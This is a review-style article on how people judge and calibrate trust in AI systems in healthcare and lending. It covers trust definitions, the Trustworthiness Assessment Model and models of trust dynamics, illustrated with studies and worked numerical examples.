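# Judging when to trust AI in healthcare and finance: models, human-AI teams and the evidence

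## What it means to trust an AI system, and what calibrated trust is

Research on trust in AI studies how people decide whether to depend on a system, and whether they do so when it deserves their trust. The field grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which people trusted too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, describes an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The same problem comes up in healthcare and finance whenever someone has to decide what to do with a system's advice about a patient, a loan or an investment.

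Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how software that marks suspicious spots on scans affects radiologists looking for aneurysms, bulges in a brain artery that can burst. Nine radiologists in Munich each read twenty scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or branching of a vessel. The three least experienced readers found every real aneurysm with the program, compared with 69% without it. But the false marks also made them less certain that nothing was wrong at those spots. They were certain in 19 of 30 readings without the program and in only 7 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

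*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how loan officers work at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

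### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, gives one of the two definitions of trust that dominate the literature. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. The paper also limits its definition to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition, which fits a colleague better than a credit model.

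Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or an automated system) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Mayer defines trust as a willingness, while Lee and See define it as an attitude that comes one step earlier. Both definitions require that the person has something to lose, and both distinguish trust from the act that may follow it. For AI, trust can be defined as a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition keeps Mayer's willingness but drops the requirement of volition.

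Reliance is the observable act of following a system's advice or delegating to it. People rely on systems they don't trust, or trust systems they don't rely on, more often than one might expect. Two of the Munich radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, because of the possible legal consequences, they would feel compelled to follow up a spot the software had marked even if they personally doubted that it was an aneurysm. They would be relying on the software without trusting it. An operator may also trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The 61% in the lending case does not show that the officers distrusted their model. The company had brought officers back in 2023 because the model, deciding alone under a legal cap on interest rates, was turning away too many applicants, so an officer who overrules it may simply be doing the job.

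*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) defines actual trustworthiness as the degree to which a system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. A novice who wants a tool that beats their own diagnoses might reasonably accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might need 95%. Trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standard. If two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want skin cancer classified with 90% accuracy, a program that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin is trustworthy only for the first. Perceived trustworthiness is how well the person believes the system meets their standards. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which can be any observable evidence, including misleading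 evidence, such as a published error rate, a colleague's opinion or the look of the interface.

These distinctions are hard to find in people's answers. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) asked lay users to rate fifteen AI predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the researchers combined trust and trustworthiness into a single score. Lay users may not separate the concepts, or they may have given similar answers because they were asked three similar questions in a row.

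### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. In the radiologist's case the four outcomes look like this:

| | The mark is right | The mark is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist follows it** | Appropriate reliance: reports a real aneurysm | Over-reliance: reports a harmless vessel loop as an aneurysm |
| **The radiologist rejects it** | Under-reliance: dismisses a real aneurysm | Appropriate reliance: dismisses the false mark |

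*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms in this sense. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, judged case by case.

Real decisions don't fit the table perfectly. If the radiologist had already spotted the aneurysm, agreeing with the software's mark doesn't show whether it influenced the decision. This is why *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. When there are more than two options, rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee the right decision. A loan officer can see that the recommended interest rate is too low and then set a worse one.

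Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can produce two outcomes, over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice where the same advice from a person would be accepted. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describe the two as opposite effects, but they are not exact opposites because aversion involves a comparison with a human adviser. An officer who ignores good advice from everybody therefore under-relies on the model without being averse to algorithms. Likewise, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation when nothing on the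 screen or in the patient's record contradicts it has over-relied without showing automation bias. Schlicker and colleagues similarly distinguish a justified assessment from an accurate one, since someone can weigh all the available cues properly and still be wrong about the system.

### Average accuracy and the single case

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the whole machine. If a program often misses small aneurysms, a doctor's trust lacks specificity when it is the same for small and large ones, even if it fits the program's overall record.

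Later authors have used "calibrated trust" loosely. Schlicker and colleagues find it defined as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, as a match between trust and some characteristic of the system (usually accuracy), and as correct behaviour, meaning accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. They object to the match with accuracy because it is unclear how a degree of trust could correspond to a property of a system. For example, it is unclear what amount of willingness corresponds to 90% accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows the problem with following such a system 90% of the time.

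Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A user who cannot tell which answers are wrong follows it at random on 90% of the questions and picks the opposite answer on the rest. Out of 1,000 questions the user follows the AI on 900, and 810 of those answers are right. On the other 100 the user gains only where the AI was wrong, which is 10 times. The total is 820, or 82%:

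0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Following the AI every time would have scored 90%. More generally, a user who follows it at random with frequency *f* is right with probability 0.9*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*), or 0.1 + 0.8*f*, which is highest when *f* is 1. Matching one's rate of following to the AI's reliability is therefore not calibration, because it means rejecting good advice at random.

A second user might also follow the AI on 900 questions but reject exactly the 100 wrong answers, and so score 100%. Both users follow the AI equally often, so their scores differ only because they reject different answers.

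Most people would fall somewhere in between, and with an accurate system, acting on their doubts can do more harm than good. Suppose a third user doubts 80 of the 100 wrong answers and only 90 of the 900 right ones, which is fairly good discernment. Acting on every doubt corrects 80 answers and spoils 90, leaving 890 right, slightly fewer than the 900 the user would get by never doubting. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, acting on doubt helps only if the user doubts wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. This threshold assumes that both errors are equally serious. The Munich radiologists thought that missing an aneurysm was much worse than chasing a false mark, and a radiologist with those priorities has reason to follow up some marks that are probably false.

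Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this separation into their theory in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They distinguish how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree from how well the person recognizes when the AI is the better guide. They also define "over-reliance" differently from the table, as siding with the AI more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. By their standard the 82% user under-relies, although half of that user's 180 mistakes come from following wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis regard following an accurate system every time as compliance, not appropriate reliance. That description is fair, but compliance is still the best policy for someone who has no way to tell when the system is wrong.

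Calibrated trust in the full sense therefore rises and falls with the system's real reliability on both the task and the case at hand. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, distinguishes knowing what a tool can and cannot do on each task from deciding whether to accept each output. A system's average reliability on a task sets the user's default, and only evidence about the case can justify an exception. One possible source of such evidence is a confidence score, the probability that a system attaches to its own answer. Scores are themselves called calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

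Calibration assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied it to problems it doesn't suit. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take before a storm. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was trustworthy about distance, but distance was the wrong criterion. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems with known options. Finding aneurysms is close to such a problem, although the right answer can still depend on expert opinion. In the Munich study, two senior neuroradiologists set the correct answers by agreement, because the definitive test, an X-ray examination of the vessels with contrast dye, was available for only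 one of the twenty scans. Lending fits less well, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Benk and Sokol's objection is strongest when people are still working out what they want, as a family may be when it asks how to invest its savings.

### Three things called "trust assessment models"

The phrase "trust assessment model" can refer to three kinds of model. The first is a psychological account of how people judge a system. For example, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues describes how a person uses cues to form a perception of a system's trustworthiness. The second kind predicts how much a given person trusts a system at a given moment. The third estimates whether the system, or one of its outputs, deserves trust, without modeling the person.

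A prediction of the user's trust can be accurate even when that trust is misplaced, so success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that combines two of them while a system is running. The testbed subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, then compares the difference with a threshold, which the designer sets lower where the risks are higher. A difference above the threshold counts as over-trust, and an equally large difference in the other direction counts as under-trust. Either one triggers a warning to the user and a prompt to the language model. The subtraction makes sense only if both estimates are sound and lie on a common scale, which is the difficulty that Schlicker and colleagues raised about matching trust to accuracy.

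### Four views on who should judge

Researchers disagree about who or what should decide when an AI system deserves trust. Some hold that users can judge well if they get the right evidence about the system. Others want software to track how much each user trusts the system and to adapt when that trust is too high or too low. Others would have the AI estimate its own reliability for each case and hand the doubtful ones to a person. Some would leave the decision to institutions such as hospitals, banks and regulators, which would grant a system trust in stages as evidence builds up.

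## The view that users can judge well if they get the right evidence

One view is that the person using an AI system should decide when to trust it, and that most people could do this well if they had better evidence. Its best theoretical support is the Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) of Schlicker and colleagues. They don't claim that users should judge alone, but their model divides a judgement into steps, so when a loan officer or a patient misjudges a system, one can ask which step failed and try to fix it. The model also gives a reason to leave the judgement to the user, because if trustworthiness depends partly on what a person needs from a system, that person usually knows something relevant that the vendor doesn't.

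### The lens model and the realistic accuracy model

TrAM draws on research into how people judge each other. People can't directly see how extraverted a stranger is, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared these cues to a lens between the observer and the hidden quality. Some cues are closely related to the quality and others hardly at all. The observer's judgement is more accurate when they give more weight to the cues that are more closely related to it.

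Later researchers put this into equations. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses the lens model to compare the decisions of language models and organizations, treats a judgement *J* as a weighted sum of cues. With *x* for the cues and *β* for the weights, this is:

*J* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

A second equation, which *Represented but misread* (2026) applies to language models, breaks down how well someone's judgements track the truth:

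*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r*ₐ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the cues predict the truth with the best possible weights, *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weights, and *G* is how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best use. *C* covers any agreement with the truth that the listed cues don't explain. If *R*ₑ is 0.8, *R*ₛ is 0.9, *G* is 0.5 and *C* is zero, the correlation is 0.36. Training that raised *G* to 1 would double the correlation to 0.72, but even a perfect judge could not exceed 0.8 without better cues.

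Judges often give evidence the wrong weight. *Whose Alignment?* cites a meta-analysis in which people did this systematically, and *Represented but misread* reports a similar failure in language models. After the training that turns them into assistants, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored the best single cue, the use of first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33.

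David Funder's 1995 realistic accuracy model gives four conditions for one person to judge another accurately: relevant cues must exist and be available, and the observer must detect them and use them properly. Schlicker and colleagues apply these conditions to AI. They keep Brunswik's lens model but don't assume that an impression is a weighted sum of cues, because they expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can change the whole impression.

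### From the system to the user's perception

TrAM starts with the system's characteristics, meaning everything anyone could in theory know about it, such as its accuracy on a given set of data, its interface and the company behind it. These facts are the same for everybody, but people's standards differ. Schlicker and colleagues compare a person's standards to a list of requirements, which depends on the person's goals, values and alternatives. The novice who accepts 85% accuracy and the expert who needs 95% may have the same requirement, that the system should do better than they would alone, and set different figures only because the expert is better at the task.

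Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system's characteristics satisfy a user's list of standards, so the same system can be more trustworthy for one user than for another. This can happen even when users have identical standards, because the system may perform differently for each of them, as with the skin cancer program that is less accurate on dark skin. Actual trustworthiness can also change while the software stays the same. A program that detects viruses becomes less accurate when a virus mutates, and a loan officer who gets better at the job may then need a better tool.

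The user fills in the list from cues, giving some requirements a tick and others a cross, and leaving blank any they don't know about. The completed list is the user's perceived trustworthiness. In TrAM, the user trusts the tool once the ticks pass a threshold, which is lower for people who trust readily. Acting on that trust requires passing a second threshold, which rises with the risks. Two officers can therefore fill in the list identically and still treat the tool's advice differently.

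### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

Consider an invented credit-scoring tool that predicts whether small businesses will repay their loans. It is right about 92% of businesses that have traded for at least three years and 74% of newer ones. Established businesses made up 80% of the vendor's test cases, so the overall accuracy is about 88%:

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 74% = 88.4%

A loan officer who mostly sees new businesses judges 80% of them correctly unaided and wants a tool that does better. By that standard, the tool is not trustworthy for most of the officer's work.

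The officer first needs relevant cues, meaning cues that correlate closely with actual trustworthiness. Accuracy on new businesses is highly relevant, much more so than the vendor's fame. The overall accuracy figure is true, but it mostly describes businesses this officer rarely sees. An officer who has only a well-known brand and a smooth sales demonstration to go on can't judge accurately, however careful they are.

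A relevant cue helps only if it is available. Suppose the vendor knows the breakdown but publishes only the 88%. The officer concludes that the tool beats 80% and starts to rely on it. That judgement is wrong but justified, because the officer used the available evidence properly. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing people in this position of poorly calibrated trust, when the remedy is to make better cues available. They also suggest giving performance figures an expiry date, which would suit a credit tool because the economy changes.

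The vendor might then publish the breakdown behind a faint link in the manual. An officer with an applicant waiting may never open it, so detection fails. Time pressure, mood and the design of the screen all affect what people notice. So do their standards, since an officer who already suspects that new businesses are harder to predict will look for the figure. The vendor could help by showing the 74% next to every new business's score.

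Even then the officer may use the cue badly. If the tool's last three predictions about new businesses were right, the officer may find this more convincing than a statistic. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people gave a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests, and other work in which early errors counted more than later ones. A tool that is right 74% of the time will get three cases in a row right about 41% of the time (0.74³), compared with 78% for one that is right 92% of the time. Three successes are therefore weak evidence that the tool is good enough. The remedy here is training, for example in what accuracy figures mean and in recognizing when the tool fails.

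### Human-like design and other irrelevant cues

People also use cues that have nothing to do with trustworthiness. TrAM's main example is human-like design, because a vendor can give any tool a name, a face and a chatty manner without improving its predictions. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested this with 1,256 people, using a financial advice system with several human-like designs. Participants who found the system more human-like trusted its competence more and felt more warmly towards it, and this trust was associated with lower perceived risk. Among people who knew little about finance, seeing the adviser as human-like was associated with lower perceived risk through greater trust in its competence, but among those who knew a lot, it was associated with higher perceived risk. The analysis used how human-like each person found the adviser, not which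 design they saw, so some of the link may run the other way, with people who already trust an adviser seeing it as more human.

The effect also varies between countries. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of the same chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm manner. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but they did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent. Design choices that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. The conversations were about non-sensitive topics, so people seeking advice on their savings might react differently. These results are consistent with TrAM, which allows for people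 using the same cue differently, but it doesn't predict who will be swayed.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations from language models made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the view that better evidence improves judgement.

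### How one person's judgement becomes another's cue

Few loan officers could test a credit model themselves, so they depend on what other people think of it. TrAM distinguishes primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, which come from other people's judgements of it. For example, a vendor tests the tool and writes documentation, a certifier uses the documentation to award a label, and managers see the label and recommend the tool to their staff. Schlicker and colleagues call this the trustworthiness propagation process, which saves much effort but also passes on errors.

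In the credit example, suppose the vendor leaves out the breakdown. The certifier checks data security and accepts the 88%. Managers who want to cut costs see the label and buy the tool, and a colleague who lends to established businesses reports that it works well. The officer now has favourable opinions from all of them, and they may all be honest. But none of them has considered new businesses, and the vendor, certifier and managers all rely on the same figure, so the officer is still wrong about the tool.

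Other errors start with deception, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, or with a colleague who doesn't know much about the system. Schlicker and colleagues are particularly wary of "trustworthy AI" labels, because people may assume that the label reflects their own standards and look less closely. They recommend that certifiers publish the standards behind such a label. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, illustrate how standards can conflict with the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage AI favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who object to such discrimination might think the AI serves their interests well but violates their values, and a single label cannot express both judgements.

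People respond to trustworthiness labels. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness. Higher ratings increased trust, willingness to use the products and the price people put on them. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling label, so they did not treat a missing label as a warning. The fictional products had no actual trustworthiness, so the experiment can't show whether labels make people's judgements more accurate, and whether certifiers deserve this influence is a question about institutions.

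### Experiments on whether people use good evidence

One encouraging result comes from a survey experiment by Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, in which 3,000 US adults evaluated medical encounters that involved AI. The AI's performance affected their trust more than any other factor, and they also responded to whether its training data were representative. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the survey gave participants the relevant cues, so it mainly tests whether people use them.

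*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment designed using TrAM. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much an adviser should invest. One group learned nothing about the quality of their automated adviser. Another learned that a well-known German testing agency had certified it, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed its correct functioning. A fourth group had a human adviser. Trust in the three automated advisers was almost identical, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with the other two automated advisers, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then told each participant that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years.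 Those who heard about a gain trusted the adviser far more, by 1.25 standard deviations, although the researchers had told everyone that market conditions were partly responsible.

Tausch and colleagues think that participants probably failed to detect or use the evidence about quality. Another explanation is that the evidence wasn't about what people wanted. The proof guaranteed that the adviser would respect a client's goals and attitude to risk, but not that it would make money, so someone who mainly wanted a profit had some reason to be unimpressed. The text also included a warning that the proof did not ensure appropriate processes. Both explanations fit TrAM. This flexibility is a strength but also a weakness, because whenever a good cue has no effect, a defender of the model can say that people overlooked it, misused it or had other standards. To find out which, researchers would have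 to measure each step separately, for example by asking people beforehand what they require and tracking their eyes to see what they notice.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* is a more direct test, because it compared people's ratings with a real system's performance. Its 418 participants each saw 15 predictions about skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. These cues sometimes conflicted. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the map agreed well with an expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11. Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. However, the researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, a highly relevant cue in TrAM's terms, so they could not learn from the system's mistakes.

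The researchers also gave participants sets of cases that differed in their mix of right and wrong predictions. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust, but on average about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance. They took this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. But performance differed between the sets, so part of that 31% would have appeared even if everyone had trusted the system equally.

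### Objections to the model

TrAM is a conceptual model, and nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly. Schlicker and colleagues accept that its concepts are hard to measure, and that people may not be able to state their standards or know which cues they used. They argue that the concepts still help explain how perceptions form, and they hope other researchers will make them measurable. That is a reasonable defence of a new theory, but there is still no standard way to calculate how accurate a real user's judgement is.

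Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying something narrower. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, applies TrAM's logic to single perceptions, such as how much a chatbot seems to make things up. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes changing the quality a cue is supposed to reflect and checking whether people's trust changes with it. With the credit tool, one group of officers could use a version that judges 74% of new businesses correctly and another group a version that judges 90% correctly, with the same kind of display. If both groups trusted the tool equally, the display would have failed, even if the officers liked it. This test doesn't require a measure of overall trustworthiness.

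A second objection is that a theory has limited practical value if everyone has different standards. Schlicker and colleagues answer that standards are not arbitrary, and they expect people to share a common understanding of trustworthiness but differ in their exact requirements and how much weight they give each one. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues interviewed 65 people about a "virtual doctor" based on a language model, and the results fit this answer. Trust ranged from none to complete and often came with conditions. People's standards and benchmarks helped to explain the differences, and the involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system was an important influence on trust. But the researchers set out to elaborate TrAM, so the interviews illustrate the model more than they test it.

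The objection that standards can be bad is harder to answer, because better evidence about a system does not help someone who is judging it by the wrong standards. Under TrAM's definition, an officer who cares only about speed would be correct to judge a fast but inaccurate tool trustworthy, though the applicants who lose out may have quite different standards. Lowering one's standards even makes a system more trustworthy by this definition, which Schlicker and colleagues consider useful when people expect near-perfection. Benk and Sokol's hiker had a similar problem, getting correct advice about the shorter path when shelter mattered more.

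The model is also less useful for individual cases. Schlicker and colleagues point out that users must decide whether a particular recommendation is among, say, the 5% that the documentation reports as wrong. But many of the cues they discuss describe the system as a whole. An officer who uses the 74% figure properly will be cautious about new businesses as a group, but the figure doesn't show which 26% of the predictions are wrong. To judge a particular prediction, the officer needs evidence about the applicant, such as a new contract that the tool didn't take into account, or a sign from the tool that this case is unusually uncertain.

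## The view that software should track the user's trust and adapt to it

Some researchers want software to do part of the judging by tracking each user's trust and adapting to it. The software might show a doctor who has stopped checking a program's diagnoses a reason to doubt the next one, or give a fuller explanation to a doctor who dismisses them all. This requires a model of how trust changes over time, and most such models come from research on factory controls, drones and self-driving cars.

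### Why one questionnaire is not enough

Studies often ask about trust only once, at the end. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), for example, 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics rated their trust in an AI assistant at an average of 5.18 out of 7. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly when they used it, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. We can't tell from the average trust rating whether they trusted the assistant less on the cases it got wrong. A doctor whose trust stayed at 5 throughout would also give the same final rating as one whose trust fell from 7 to 5 after a bad mistake by the assistant, although the second doctor may be about to stop using it.

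In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 memory tests. Participants first saw a series of pictures. Each test then showed them two pictures, only one of which they had seen before. They chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. On average, right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

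The size of the change in trust also depended on the participant's own answers. Trust fell 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, but only 3.7 when they kept their right answer. Trust rose 1.9 points when right advice corrected a participant's mistake and 1.2 when the advice confirmed what the participant already thought. If the same holds in medicine, two doctors who see the same AI error may lose different amounts of trust, depending on whether they caught it.

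### Trust compared with self-confidence

Yang and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, which John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each of two faults. Lee and Moray's time-series model calculates trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Because each value feeds into the next, one fault can lower trust for several trials.

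Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used both people's trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control to explain when they used the automatic controls. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. The model also described their behaviour in a further experiment with different faults.

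According to the rule from this research, people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the job by hand. Suppose a senior radiologist rates the software at 7 out of 10 and their own reading at 9, while a trainee rates the software at 5 and their own reading at 3. The trainee will rely on the software more despite trusting it less, so a program that tracked only trust in the software would predict both people's behavior incorrectly.

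The rule describes what people do, but people should not always follow it. If the radiologist who rated their self-confidence at 9 is overconfident, following the rule leads them to reject help they need. Yang and colleagues also argue that trust and self-confidence are probably linked, because people's trust rose more when the aid was right and they were wrong. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two as independent.

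### Inferring trust from behaviour

Asking people to rate their trust after every decision would be impractical on a busy ward. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) instead infers trust from what people do. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed it for people who supervise a robot and occasionally take over from it. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) used it in a system where a robot behaves more conservatively when it loses a person's trust. Xu tested such robots in simulations and in the field, including with an autonomous car.

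OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network that represents a person's trust in a robot as a chain of hidden values, one for each moment. Each value depends on the previous one and on how well the robot has just performed, and it affects how likely the person is to take over. The program uses Bayes' rule to estimate these values from the robot's performance and the person's takeovers. A separate copy of the model is fitted to each person's habits.

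An invented lending example shows the basic step. Suppose a program thinks a loan officer is equally likely to have high or low trust in a credit model. From past data, it expects an officer with high trust to overrule the model in 20% of cases and one with low trust to do so in 60%. The officer now overrules it. The probability that trust is low rises from 50% to 75%:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

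The program carries this estimate forward and revises it after the next case.

The weakness of this approach is that people also overrule a system for reasons other than distrust. The Chinese loan officers, for example, may have overruled their model because that was their job. Self-confidence and workload also affect behaviour. A program that treated every override as a sign of distrust might discourage an officer from doing something useful.

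### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler model, which estimates trust from the system's record of successes and failures. They wanted it to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people gain experience with the system.

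The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *α* and *β*. One can think of *α* as the weight of the person's good experiences and *β* as the weight of the bad ones, including whatever attitude they started with. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds a fixed amount, *w_s*, to *α*. Each failure adds another fixed amount, *w_f*, to *β*. These amounts differ between people.

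Suppose *α* is 60 and *β* is 40, so that trust is 0.60. Guo and Yang use weights of *w_s* = 20 and *w_f* = 50 to illustrate the model. After one success, trust rises to 0.67:

(60 + 20) / (60 + 20 + 40) = 80 / 120 = 0.67

After one failure instead, it falls to 0.40:

60 / (60 + 40 + 50) = 60 / 150 = 0.40

The failure therefore moves trust three times as far as the success. When trust is already low, a failure can move it less than a success does, because there is little trust left to lose. If *α* is 10 and *β* is 90, a success raises trust from 0.10 to 0.25, while a failure lowers it only to 0.07.

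In the model, trust settles down as the user gains experience, because each new success or failure changes it less. With *α* at 600 and *β* at 400, trust is again 0.60, but a success now raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57.

To find where it settles, suppose the system is right with a constant probability *r*. After *n* cases it will have succeeded about *rn* times and failed about (1 − *r*)*n* times. If the starting values are *α*₀ and *β*₀, trust is then roughly:

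(*α*₀ + *rn* *w_s*) / (*α*₀ + *β*₀ + *rn* *w_s* + (1 − *r*)*n* *w_f*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *n* turns the starting values into *α*₀/*n* and *β*₀/*n*, which shrink towards zero as the cases accumulate. What remains is:

long-run trust = *r* *w_s* / (*r* *w_s* + (1 − *r*) *w_f*)

The same weights give long-run trust of 18 / (18 + 5), or 0.78, for a system that is right 90% of the time and 14 / (14 + 15), or 0.48, for one that is right 70% of the time. Long-run trust equals reliability only if the two weights are the same.

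### What the gap between 0.78 and 0.9 means

The gap shows that someone who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes will settle at a trust rating below the system's reliability, and that more experience of the same kind won't close the gap. It doesn't show that this person believes the system is right only 78% of the time, or that they reject good advice. Reported trust is not a probability estimate, and the participants whose data Guo and Yang used rated the system's reliability and their trust in it separately.

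The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment show how much the number depends on the question. The same people rated the same aid on the 0 to 100 scale and then on two longer questionnaires, with these average results:

| The aid's reliability | Rating after the last test | 12-question scale | 8-question scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
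| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures rise with the aid's reliability. But it would be arbitrary to say that people under-trusted the 90% aid by 8, 25 or 18 points. To know whether their trust was too low, researchers would have to ask people how often they thought the aid was right, or look at which advice they rejected.

Giving failures more weight than successes can also be reasonable. Radiologists who, like those in Munich, fear missed aneurysms more than false marks have good reason to lose more trust after one miss than they gain after one success.

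### Testing the model

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, helped them find the threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data to learn what values of *α*₀, *β*₀, *w_s* and *w_f* were typical, then adjusted those values to fit the person's own ratings. The average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a version of OPTIMo.

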